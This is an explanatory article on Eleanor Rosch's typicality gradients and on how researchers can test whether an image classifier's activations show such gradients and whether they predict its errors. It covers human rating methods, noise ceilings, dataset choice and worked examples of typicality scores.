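# Rosch's typicality gradients in image classifiers and errors on atypical inputs

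## What Rosch found, and how an image classifier represents categories

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as bird, chair or truck. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on pictures that people have labelled sets the numbers used in that arithmetic. A good classifier outputs "bird" for both a photograph of a robin and a photograph of a penguin.

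People consider a robin a better example of a bird than some other animals they also call birds. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that people largely agree on such judgements, and that the judgements predict how quickly and accurately people sort things into categories. An item's typicality is how good an example of its category it is. A typicality gradient is a stable ordering of a category's members from better to poorer examples.

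Both pictures have the same label, so the label can't show whether the robin is a better example of a bird for the classifier. The network's internal activations differ between the two pictures, and those for the robin may or may not be closer to the center of the network's learned representation of birds.

Classifiers sometimes assign a high probability to a wrong answer, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) calls a silent failure. If errors are more common on atypical examples of a category, a typicality score could flag doubtful answers before anyone has checked them. Such a pattern is plausible because everyday categories are varied. *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter of Noba's open psychology textbook, describes a program that learns that robins, swallows and ducks are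 birds and may then miss a cardinal or a peacock. Modern classifiers train on far more varied pictures, but a training set usually covers some kinds of bird better than others, and the kinds it covers poorly need not be the ones that people find atypical.

### The all-or-none view

Rosch's findings counted against an account of categories that Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, trace back to Aristotle. On this account, every category has defining features that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. A square, for example, is a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles. Any figure that meets those conditions is a square, and no square is more of a square than another. Similarly, a penguin with the defining features of a bird is as much a bird as a robin is, so the account gives no basis for ranking one above the other.

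The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had already attacked this account in 1953, with the example of games. Solitaire has no opposing team, ring-around-a-rosy has no winner, and whistling is amusing without being a game. He suggested that the members of such a category share a family resemblance, in which each has something in common with some of the others but little or nothing is common to all. Smith and Medin point out that this is not a disproof, since games might have defining features that nobody has found.

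Ordinary speech also reflects degrees of typicality. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), observes that it is correct to say a penguin is "technically" a bird but not that a robin is, because a robin is a bird without qualification. In a sentence about twenty birds twittering on the telephone wires, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ridiculous.

### Measuring family resemblance

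Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked what causes the gradient. They hypothesized that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of contrasting categories. Contrasting categories are those people might see as alternatives, as sofa is to chair.

To test the idea of resemblance within a category, Rosch and Mervis picked 20 items from each of six broad categories: furniture, vehicle, fruit, weapon, vegetable and clothing. The items ranged from very good examples of the category to very poor ones (from chair to telephone, for furniture). Four hundred psychology students each received six items, one per category, and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, so that 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added ones that plainly applied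 to an item but that nobody had listed for it.

The typicality ratings came from an earlier study by Rosch, in which people rated on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category. Later researchers have questioned what such ratings measure, but *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) still used Rosch's 1975 ratings, which cover 552 items in ten categories, as part of a human baseline for language models.

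An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes, where an attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it. An invented category of four birds illustrates the calculation.

| Bird | Attributes, with weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | wings (4), flies (3), sings (2), small (2) | 11 |
| Sparrow | wings (4), flies (3), sings (2), small (2) | 11 |
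| Eagle | wings (4), flies (3), large (1) | 8 |
| Penguin | wings (4), swims (1) | 5 |

Wings add four points because all four birds have them, while swimming adds one because only the penguin swims. The example puts the penguin at a slight disadvantage by listing only two attributes for it. In the real data, typical and atypical items had about the same number of attributes, but they differed in how many other items shared those attributes. Even if the penguin gains two attributes of its own, say "black and white" and "lives on ice", its score rises only to 7 and it stays last.

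Adding raw counts assumes the step from one item to two matters as much as the step from 18 to 19. Rosch and Mervis doubted this and repeated the calculation with the natural logarithm of each count. The four birds would then score about 3.9, 3.9, 2.5 and 1.4, in the same order as before.

Rosch and Mervis found that the ordering by family resemblance closely matched the ordering by typicality. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings agree exactly, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. With logarithms the range was 0.84 to 0.93, so the choice of scale made little difference.

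The lists also gave little support to the all-or-none view. In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Some of the shared attributes could not define their category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things. The best examples of a category had a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has common features, even when they cannot name any, because they are thinking of its best examples.

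For five of the categories, students also rated how similar each pair of items was, and a scaling program turned the ratings into a map on which similar items lie close together. Items with higher family resemblance lay nearer the centre of the map, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. A neural network also turns each picture into a point in a space. If its categories have the structure that Rosch and Mervis found, pictures of typical members should lie towards the middle of their category.

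### Contrasting categories and cue validity

Rosch and Mervis could test the role of contrast only indirectly for the broad categories, because students gave no consistent answer when asked what a piece of furniture might be if it were not furniture. They instead had 400 other students name three categories for each item. An item's own category dominated the answers more clearly when the item was more typical, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.83 across five categories.

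Cue validity expresses the same idea statistically. The cue validity of an attribute for a category is the frequency with which the attribute occurs in that category, divided by its total frequency over all the relevant categories. Suppose we compare the four birds above with four fish, all of which swim. Wings occur only among the birds, so their cue validity for "bird" is 4/4, or 1. Swimming occurs in one bird and four fish, so its cue validity for "bird" is 1/5, or 0.2. The penguin's swimming therefore adds little to its resemblance to other birds, and it is also evidence for "fish".

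### Pictures and the basic level

These experiments used words and categories as broad as furniture, whereas image classifiers work on pictures and mostly on narrower categories. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) found that one level of naming, which they called the basic level, stands out. Chair is at the basic level, with furniture above it and kitchen chair below. Two hundred students listed attributes for names at all three levels, and the researchers counted those that at least six students gave for the same name. There were three for furniture, an average of nine for chair, table and lamp, and about ten for kinds such as kitchen chair. Most of the information is therefore gained in going from furniture to chair. When students named pictures freely, they used the basic-level name more than 98% of the time.

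Rosch and colleagues had expected eagle or sparrow to be the basic level, but "bird" already had 11 attributes, compared with about 15 for the particular birds. For these city-dwelling students, bird itself was the everyday category, so it is a reasonable one to test. The penguin is a harder case because Rosch and colleagues thought that very unusual members probably form classes of their own, so that a person may recognise a penguin first as a penguin and only then as a bird.

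The third experiment by Rosch and Mervis is the closest to a test of a classifier. It used pictures of objects in six basic-level categories: car, truck, airplane, chair, table and lamp. For each category, two judges chose 15 pictures, ranging in roughly equal steps from the best example to the worst one that people would still clearly call a member of the category. Thirty-two volunteers rated the pictures for typicality, and another 150 listed attributes. The rank correlations between family resemblance and typicality ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Because the judges deliberately spread the pictures from best to worst, a high correlation was easier to reach than it would have been with randomly chosen pictures.

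Rosch also used basic-level categories to test directly how typicality relates to overlap with contrasting categories. Students gave sofa, stool and cushion as the nearest alternatives to chair, and truck, bus and motorcycle as the nearest to car. Pictures that shared more attributes with those alternatives tended to be less typical, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

### Errors and reaction times

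Everyday categories already exist, so researchers can only correlate their properties. To test whether family resemblance produces typicality, Rosch and Mervis built artificial categories from strings of letters. In one design, the six strings formed a chain: JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. The middle two share the most letters with the rest and have a family resemblance score of 21, while the two at the ends score 15. Ten students saw each string with its letters scrambled and learned to tell this category from another by pressing one of two keys.

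While learning, participants made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end ones. Even after two error-free runs and further practice, they responded faster to the middle strings (560 milliseconds) than to the end ones (692 milliseconds). They also ranked the middle strings as the best examples. In a second design, errors rose from 2.4 on the strings with the most family resemblance to 9.5 on those with the least. When all the strings shared letters equally, there were no reliable differences.

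These results give some reason to hope that typicality will predict a classifier's errors, but they are far from proving it. The students made their errors while learning, on strings they saw repeatedly with feedback, whereas the errors that matter in a classifier come after training, on new pictures. An ordinary classifier also has no reaction time to compare, because it does the same amount of arithmetic for every picture.

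In a last experiment, Rosch and Mervis tested the effect of contrast with a rival category. They used strings with equal family resemblance but varied how much their letters overlapped with the rival's. Errors rose from 7.1 for the strings with least overlap to 12.6 for those with most, and reaction times rose from 909 to 1,125 milliseconds. The students also ranked the overlapping strings as poorer examples. So an item can be atypical because it shares little with its own category or because it shares a lot with a rival one. A score taken from a network may reflect only one of these causes.

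### What a gradient leaves open

Rosch stressed that typicality findings do not establish how the mind stores a category. The word "prototype" can mean the best example of a category or its central tendency, and it easily suggests a mental picture of the ideal bird. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch calls talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" for what are really judgements of degree. People could arrive at the same gradient by counting how often attributes occur, by comparing each new item with remembered members of the category, or by hearing from others which coats are real coats. Typicality findings can still rule out some theories, such as one that predicts people take equally long to verify good and bad examples.

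Smith and Medin reach a similar conclusion starting from the classical view. Experiments on how people use concepts reflect the process of categorising as well as the stored concept. Someone might hold a strict definition of a bird but still recognise birds by quickly checking for wings and song. The typicality gradient would then come from that check rather than from the definition.

Likewise, a network that gives robins higher scores than penguins does not necessarily contain a prototype bird, whether a best example or a central tendency. But researchers can record the numbers a network computes at every stage between the picture and the answer, which Rosch could not do with her human subjects.

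### From picture to confidence

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the list of numbers a layer produces for one picture is its activation vector. The most useful layer here is the penultimate one, the last before the network computes its category scores. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) takes its measurements there because the features are already specialised for the task but have not yet been reduced to one score per category. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) describes the penultimate vector in ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers, as having 512 numbers, so each picture is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. The average of these vectors over a category's training pictures is the class mean, an obvious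 candidate for a prototype in the sense of a central tendency.

Next, the network computes a raw score for each category, called a logit. Every category has its own set of weights, one for each number in the activation vector. The network multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The logit is w · h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is the category's weights and b is the constant.

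The last step, called softmax, turns logits into probabilities. The network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives one probability per category, and the probabilities sum to one when exactly one category can be correct (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). The category with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

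Suppose a network has only three categories, and a picture of a robin gets logits of 4 for bird, 2 for fish and 1 for airplane. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A picture of a penguin with logits of 2, 1.5 and 0 gets about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The network labels both pictures "bird", but with lower confidence for the penguin.

Confidence measures how far the winning category leads its rivals, which is one of several reasons not to read it as typicality. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a picture with logits of 9, 7 and 6 gets exactly the same probabilities as the robin with 4, 2 and 1, although its logit for bird is more than twice as high. Confidence is therefore closer to what Rosch and Mervis measured with contrasting categories than to family resemblance within a category.

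A network's confidence also reflects how many examples of something it has seen. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with one cat and 100 dogs, which leads to low confidence on cats. A network might likewise be unsure about penguins just because its training set had few of them. For people, however, Rosch and Mervis report that an item's frequency does not correlate with its typicality.

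The same confidence score can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different networks. When a well-calibrated network is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in a thousand categories. Older networks tended to be overconfident, meaning their confidence exceeded their accuracy, while newer ones such as ConvNeXt were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger (0.094 against 0.038).

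Finally, the network's categories may not match human ones. ImageNet has no single "bird" category, only many kinds of bird. One can add up their probabilities, as *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) did to get scores for "rabbit" and "duck". But if a network gives "king penguin" a probability of 0.97, its bird score is at least 0.97, as high as many robins would get. The sum measures the network's confidence that the picture contains a bird, not how typical that bird is.

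Training doesn't directly teach the network typicality either, because the labels are all-or-none and don't mark a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. In the usual method, the network's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. The penalty is 0.17 for the robin above and 0.55 for the penguin, and for every bird it falls to zero only at a probability of one. Any gradient that appears must come from the pictures and the way the network learns.

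### Four questions for a test

Testing whether a classifier has Rosch's kind of category structure requires answering four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

1. Is there a stable gradient? Any set of pictures will come out in some order, because the activations differ. The order is only of interest if it holds up with new pictures of the same things and with a network trained afresh.

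2. Does the gradient centre on a prototype? Pictures could score highly because they lie near the class mean, but also because they resemble a few individual training pictures, as exemplar theories would have it, or because they are far from any rival category.

3. Does it match the human gradient? A network could have a perfectly stable order based on background or camera angle, which people ignore when they judge how good a bird is.

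4. Does it predict errors? A network could rank birds just as people do and still make its mistakes elsewhere, or have an order that looks strange to people but tracks its mistakes well. For the score to be of practical use, it also has to catch errors that the network's own confidence misses.

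## Choosing images and collecting human typicality judgements

To compare a classifier's typicality gradient with the human one, researchers need a set of images and people's typicality judgements of them. They choose the category level first, because it determines how the images should differ.

### Photographs of mugs or kinds of bird

A researcher can collect photographs of better and worse examples of one narrow category, such as mugs, or compare the kinds within a broader category, such as robins and penguins among birds. Rosch used both designs, but they test a classifier in different ways.

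Researchers can collect typicality ratings for individual photographs within one ImageNet category, such as coffee mug. Training pushes the network to give every mug the same label, however unusual the mug, so any typicality gradient among the mugs is structure inside a single learned category. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) used this design in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*. They chose eight ImageNet categories, including banana, coffee mug, pillow and teapot, because people know them well and their members vary a lot. Many other ImageNet categories, such as wire-haired fox terrier, are too narrow for this purpose.

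With birds, typicality is a property of the kind, and people can judge it from the word "penguin" alone. ImageNet has labels only for kinds of bird, so training separates king penguins from all the others, and the researcher has to construct the bird category afterwards, for example by averaging the activation vectors of all the bird pictures. If robins then lie nearer the average than penguins do, that reflects similarity between learned categories, not a gradient within one. Training a network with a single label for all birds would make the two tests more alike.

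The category level also affects what counts as an error. A network that labels a penguin "puffin" is wrong by ImageNet's list but right that the picture shows a bird. Mugs have only one correct label, so they are simpler to use in a study of errors.

### Four measures of typicality

Goodness ratings are the most direct measure of typicality. Lake and colleagues used Rosch and Mervis's instructions to ask 30 people to rate each picture from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). Participants saw all 16 pictures in a category before rating any, so they knew the range. Every picture gets a score on the same scale, but people use the scale differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 5. Besides typicality, a rating can also reflect how familiar the object is or how attractive the photograph is.

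Best–worst choice avoids the problem of scales, because people only pick the best and worst examples from a set. Ehinger, Xiao and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating scene typicality from human ratings and image features*, used it for 124,901 photographs of places in 706 categories. Each trial showed 20 photographs from one category, and the participant picked the three best examples and then the three worst. A photograph's score is

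(times chosen as best − 0.9 × times chosen as worst) / times shown.

A photograph that appeared 12 times, with six votes for best and one for worst, would score (6 − 0.9)/12, or about 0.43. The 0.9 weight is arbitrary and mainly breaks ties. Ehinger and colleagues report that any value from 0.5 to just under 1 gives nearly the same order.

Choices of this kind are relative, so people may pick a mediocre mug if the others in its set are worse. Ehinger and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing a new random set for every trial, so that each photograph was compared with many others. They also told participants that they were choosing illustrations for a dictionary, which may have led them to favour clear photographs as well as typical places.

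Some pictures would look typical even if people voted at random. Ehinger and colleagues therefore simulated random votes and compared the top score in each category with the real one. In 401 of the 706 categories, the real top score was at least three standard deviations above the average simulated top score. In 46, including familiar categories such as closet and factory, it was within one standard deviation of that average. The pictures in these categories may have been too alike for any to stand out. This check is worth running before using a category, because a network can't match a typicality ranking that doesn't exist.

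Production frequency is the number of people who mention an item when asked to list members of a category. It needs no rating scale, and typical members tend to come up early and often. But it works only for kinds with names, since nobody would list a particular photograph of a mug. It also depends on how well people know the word, so someone who has never heard of a puffin can't list it, however typical a bird it is.

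Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) encountered the same familiarity confound with a different task in *THINGSplus*. Their participants sorted eight words at a time from most to least typical of a category. The instructions explained typicality using the game show *Family Feud*, with more typical items being those that more people would say first. The first version of the experiment did not control for familiarity, so the researchers repeated it with a box for unknown words. The box helps less with words that participants only half know, and the game-show explanation probably still favours familiar ones.

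Label agreement is the share of people who give a picture the expected name. Stoinski and colleagues asked at least 20 people to name the main object in each of 26,107 photographs, and on average 66% of the answers matched the database's word. Agreement can be low because the picture is ambiguous or poor, because participants split between synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", or because some used a broader name. Giving people a fixed list of labels, as CIFAR-10H does, removes the synonyms but not the other causes. Agreement also doesn't distinguish between clear members of a category. Nearly everyone would call both a plain white mug and a mug shaped like a pig "mug", though the pig-shaped one is surely the poorer example.

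Typicality scores for photographs should come from goodness ratings or best–worst choices. Label agreement is worth collecting separately, as a measure of ambiguity.

### Doubtful members

Typicality and membership are easy to confuse, because people become less sure that something belongs to a category as it becomes less typical. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were.

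The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members of a category, such as chair for furniture, and about unrelated items, such as cucumber. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them between sessions. In one list in the paper's appendix, about 2% of answers went against the majority for an item with a typicality rating of 9.42 out of 10, compared with 47% for an item rated 6.92. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

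The students disagreed with each other and also changed their own answers, which suggests that even individuals have no fixed boundary for a category. Some of the least typical pictures may therefore have no settled correct label, and a classifier can't fairly be marked wrong on those.

Older typicality norms include some items that are not members of the category. One set that *From Tokens to Thoughts* digitised lists "bat" as an atypical bird. Photographs have the same problem. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, inspected 1,500 categories of five pictures each and kept only the 785 in which all five clearly belonged to the named category. Their main results were much the same with all 1,500, but a study of errors would be more sensitive to wrong labels. The simplest precaution is to ask people both whether each picture shows the named object, such as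 a mug, and how good an example it is.

### Graded ratings for strict categories

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested the rating method itself in *What some concepts might not be*. They used everyday categories, such as fruit and vehicle, and strictly defined ones: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. If graded ratings are a sign of family resemblance, the strictly defined categories should not produce them.

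Armstrong and colleagues found that people rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and in a second experiment people were faster to confirm that the better examples were odd. In a third experiment, the researchers first asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. These participants said it was not for "odd number" and the other strict categories, but still gave those categories graded ratings.

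People rate some odd numbers as more typical than others, even though all odd numbers meet the definition equally. Graded ratings alone therefore don't establish that membership is graded or that a category is built on family resemblance. Similarly, an order among a network's activations is weak evidence for a prototype, since a category with a strict rule would show such an order too. To measure the problem, a researcher could include a strictly defined category, such as triangles, and compare its gradient with that of mugs.

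The ratings are still useful because people responded faster to odd numbers rated as better examples, so the ratings reflected something that affects performance. Whether typicality predicts a classifier's errors is also a question about performance, and it doesn't depend on whether category membership comes in degrees.

### Ideals and frequency

Typicality has sources other than family resemblance. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, examined three possible sources. The first is closeness to the category's central tendency, which is what Rosch and Mervis measured. The second is closeness to an ideal, a property that would best serve the category's purpose. The third is frequency of instantiation, or how often people meet an item as a member of the category. This differs from how common the item is overall, since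 people see tree stumps fairly often, for instance, but seldom as furniture.

Ideals matter most in categories that people form for a purpose. The ideal food to eat on a diet, for example, would have no calories, although hardly any food has none. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories*, closeness to the ideal predicted typicality in such categories, but family resemblance did not. Later studies found that ideals are also central to ordinary categories.

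People may judge typicality against an ideal example, which complicates any comparison with a class mean, because the mean captures only the central tendency. Lake and colleagues suspected that their participants compared bananas with a perfect yellow one without spots, while most real bananas have some marks. If a network ranks a spotted banana highly and people don't, the network's category may still be centred on an average banana.

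Separate ratings can help to tell these sources apart. A second group of people could rate how close each banana is to an ideal one, and a third group could rate how often they come across bananas like it. A partial correlation then measures how well the network's scores follow human typicality ratings among pictures with similar ideal and frequency ratings. The groups should be different people, since someone who has just compared bananas to an ideal may use the same standard when rating typicality.

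### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Human ratings contain noise, and researchers shouldn't penalize a network for failing to predict it. Split-half reliability estimates this noise. The researcher randomly divides the raters into two halves, averages each image's ratings within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. The following invented example uses five mugs, rated on a scale where 7 is most typical.

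| Mug | First half of raters | Second half of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 6.6 (rank 1) | 6.1 (rank 2) |
| Striped | 6.2 (rank 2) | 6.4 (rank 1) |
| Glass | 4.9 (rank 3) | 4.0 (rank 4) |
| Square | 4.4 (rank 4) | 4.6 (rank 3) |
| Shaped like a pig | 2.1 (rank 5) | 2.5 (rank 5) |

Four mugs differ by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 4. For n pictures without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). With five pictures, that is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. In practice, researchers repeat the split many times and average the results, because a single split can give a correlation that is too high or too low by chance.

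The figure of 0.8 is the reliability of half the raters. The average over all of them is less noisy, and the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates its reliability as 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. Even a network that had the true order exactly right would not correlate perfectly with this average, because the average still contains some noise. Its expected correlation is about the square root of the reliability, which is 0.94 here. That is the noise ceiling. A network that scored 0.70 on these mugs would have reached about three-quarters of what was possible. (Both formulas assume ordinary correlations, so for ranks they are approximations.)

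Lake and colleagues found split-half correlations from 0.85 for soap dispensers to 0.97 for table lamps, and used the average, 0.92, as an approximate upper limit. Since they compared their networks with the average of all 30 raters, the limit would be slightly higher by the formulas above, at about 0.98.

A noise ceiling depends on what the network has to predict. Inbar and Golan tested how well networks predicted which of five pictures a person would choose as the most typical and which as the least. There are 20 possible pairs, so guessing succeeds 5% of the time. They estimated a ceiling of 32.75% by leaving out one participant at a time and measuring how well the others' answers predicted that person's. Predicting exactly what one person will choose is much harder than predicting the average of 30, which is why this ceiling looks low beside a correlation of 0.98.

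People can give highly reliable ratings without judging typicality. Stoinski and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.97 for their typicality scores, after the Spearman–Brown correction. But the scores correlate at 0.74 with Rosch's ratings for the 207 shared items, and at 0.88 with newer 0-to-10 ratings of objects from the same database. Random noise can explain little of the gap with Rosch's ratings, and the likelier causes are the wording of the task, the choice of participants and the decades between the studies. A network that correlated at 0.74 with Rosch's ratings would therefore match them as well as a large modern human study does.

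### How many pictures

More raters make each picture's score more precise, but they don't make up for having few pictures. If two orderings are unrelated, their rank correlation still varies by chance around zero, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 1) for n pictures. Lake and colleagues used 16 pictures per category, which gives a standard error of 1/√15, or about 0.26.

| Pictures | Standard error | Range of about 95% of chance results |
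|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.26 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 27 | 0.20 | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.14 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.4 on 16 mugs could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.7 probably isn't, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. With 100 pictures, the interval would be about 0.6 to 0.8. Sixteen mugs are therefore too few to reliably tell which of two similar networks is closer to people.

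Averaging over eight unrelated categories of 16 pictures each reduces the standard error of the correlation from 0.26 for one category to 0.26/√8, or about 0.09. Hundreds of categories with only five pictures each can also show a clear effect together. One such category shows almost nothing on its own, because five pictures in random order match the human order exactly once in 120 times.

When the test compares kinds, the sample size is the number of kinds. Twelve photographs of each of 27 kinds of bird make 324 pictures, but there are only 27 human typicality scores. Treating all 324 pictures as independent would give a standard error of 0.06 instead of the correct value of about 0.20.

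### Choosing the photographs

The pictures should be ones the network wasn't trained on. Lake and colleagues used none from ImageNet's training set, because a network might score a photograph highly just for having trained on it. This is harder to ensure for networks trained on huge collections from the web. Taking new photographs is the safest solution, but if the training set is available, searching it for near-duplicates takes less work. Stoinski and colleagues did something similar, using a neural network to find new photographs that were too close to ones already in their database.

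A photograph of an ordinary mug from directly above is an unusual picture of a typical object, and it may be harder for a network to classify than a strange mug seen from the side. Lake and colleagues therefore looked for objects that varied as much as possible, but only used images that showed a single large object in a standard view with nothing in front of it. If viewpoint has to vary, it should vary equally among good and poor examples. Raters also need to know whether to judge the object or the photograph.

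If most of the typical mugs are photographed on kitchen tables and most of the atypical ones in shop displays, a network could reproduce the human typicality ranking from the backgrounds alone. A plain background removes that clue, but it may be unusual for a network trained on everyday photographs. If every mug is photographed in the same few places, the scenes stay natural and the background no longer indicates typicality.

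Stoinski and colleagues set fairly strict quality rules for the one new photograph they added for each kind of object. They required natural colours and excluded pictures with an altered background. They also avoided blur, poor exposure, watermarks, human faces and writing on the object, especially its own name, such as the word "toothpaste" on a tube.

Each kind of object needs several photographs. If the only robin is a blur in flight and the only penguin is a sharp portrait, a low score for the robin reflects the photographs rather than the kind of bird. Averaging the network's scores over 12 photographs of each kind reduces this chance variation by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12.

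Finally, measuring a typicality gradient and estimating how often a network fails are best done with different sets of pictures. A set spread evenly from very typical to very atypical mugs shows the gradient well, but it contains far more atypical mugs than the network would normally be given. A second set, sampled at random from the pictures the network will have to label, gives realistic error rates.

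### Existing datasets

Several collections of human judgements are large enough to save a researcher most of this work. In *ViSpa (Vision Spaces)*, Günther, Marelli and colleagues (2023) collected typicality judgements for photographs while studying a system that represents pictures with a neural network's activations. For each of 1,500 categories, 30 to 33 people saw the same five photographs and picked the most and the least typical. Researchers therefore can't use the judgements to compare a photograph's typicality with that of any photograph outside its set. Inbar and Golan suggest this may be why reweighting a network's features to fit the judgements did not improve predictions of new judgements, and they call for larger datasets.

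The typicality scores from Stoinski and colleagues suit tests that compare kinds of object. They cover 1,448 of the 1,854 kinds in the image database *THINGS*, grouped into 53 broad categories. Before exclusions, at least 50 people judged each word. An item's score is its average position in their sorting and ranges from 0 to 0.875. Among animals, dog scores highest (0.85) and coral lowest (0.02).

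These are judgements of words, so a researcher cannot use them to rank one photograph of a dog above another. The database has at least 12 photographs of each kind, so the researcher can average a network's scores across them. The 27 birds range from eagle (0.70) to puffin (0.11), but robin is missing because people shown a robin consistently called it a "bird". For the same reason, dropping every photograph that people failed to name exactly would be unwise. It could remove clear pictures of less familiar birds, which are needed for the lower end of the gradient.

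| Source | What people judged | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | Photographs within a category | Rating from 1 to 7 | 8 categories, 16 photographs each |
| Günther and colleagues | Photographs within a category | Best and worst of five | 1,500 categories, 5 photographs each |
| Ehinger and colleagues | Photographs of places | Three best and three worst of 20 | 706 categories, 124,901 photographs |
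| Stoinski and colleagues | Words for kinds of object | Sorting eight words | 53 categories, 1,448 kinds |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg | Words for kinds of object | Typicality rating and yes-or-no membership | 540 item–category pairs |

*Untypical scene exemplars are easier to remember, but harder to categorize* (Atzert, Děchtěrenko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether typicality affects how well people remember a scene and how easily they categorise it. But one kind of place often merges into another, as a forest does into a mountainside, so atypical scenes are more likely than atypical mugs to be borderline members of their category. Photographs of everyday objects are therefore easier to interpret in a first test of a classifier's typicality gradient.

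## Computing typicality scores from a model's activations

To compare a network with people's typicality ratings, a researcher needs a score from the network for each photograph. Researchers can compute this score in several ways, which can rank the same photographs differently because they are based on different assumptions about the shape of a category.

### The procedure

The steps are much the same for most scores:

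1. Choose a layer, usually the penultimate one.
2. Run the training images through the network and save the activation vector of each image.
3. Average the vectors in each category to get its class mean, and measure how widely they spread around it.
4. Run held-out images, which the network did not train on, through the same layer and score each one.
5. Rank the held-out images within each category.

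Some scores need fewer steps. A logit uses the classifier's own weights, so it doesn't need steps 2 and 3. A nearest-neighbour score uses the saved vectors without averaging them.

Neural collapse is another reason, besides familiarity, that the images in step 4 should be new. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discuss this effect, in which a category's activation vectors bunch tightly around their mean late in training. It often happens for the training images but not for new ones. An ordinary new mug may therefore lie further from the class mean than nearly all the training mugs, so it should be ranked against other new mugs. A training image would also be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

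To compare typicality scores with human ratings, the researcher should measure each mug against the mug category, even if the network labelled it a bucket. When the scores are used to flag errors in deployment, the true label is not yet known, so each score has to be based on the predicted category or on all the categories at once.

The highest-ranked images may not make a good set of examples, since the five most typical mugs could all be plain white. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) separately measures how typical each image is, how well a set represents its category and how varied the set is.

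### Four points in two dimensions

Real activation vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose category A has its class mean at (2, 0) and category B at (−2, 0). The two categories are equally common and have the same spread, with a variance of 1 in each direction and no correlation between the directions. In other words, their covariance matrix is the identity matrix. The network then receives four new pictures, all of them members of A:

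- The central picture, at (2, 0), is exactly at the class mean.
- The exaggerated picture, at (5, 0), lies beyond the mean, on the side away from B.
- The borderline picture, at (0.2, 0), is almost halfway to B.
- The odd picture, at (2, 4), is far from A's mean in a direction that does not separate A from B.

Some scores need individual training images, so let A have four, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and let B have their mirror images. These points have exactly the means and spread described above.

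| Score for category A | Central | Exaggerated | Borderline | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to class mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Squared distance to class mean | 0 | 9 | 3.24 | 16 |
| Summed similarity to training images | 1.47 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Distance to nearest training image | 1.41 | 2.24 | 1.28 | 3.16 |
| Logit | 2 | 8 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Log-odds for A over B | 8 | 20 | 0.8 | 8 |
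| Confidence | 0.9997 | nearly 1 | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| Atypicality score | 1.84 | 6.34 | 3.46 | 9.84 |

A higher number means a less typical picture for the two distances and the atypicality score, and a more typical one for the other scores. The central picture ranks first by distance to the class mean, second by distance to the nearest training image, and joint second by logit. The odd picture ranks last by every measure of distance but has the same confidence score as the central picture.

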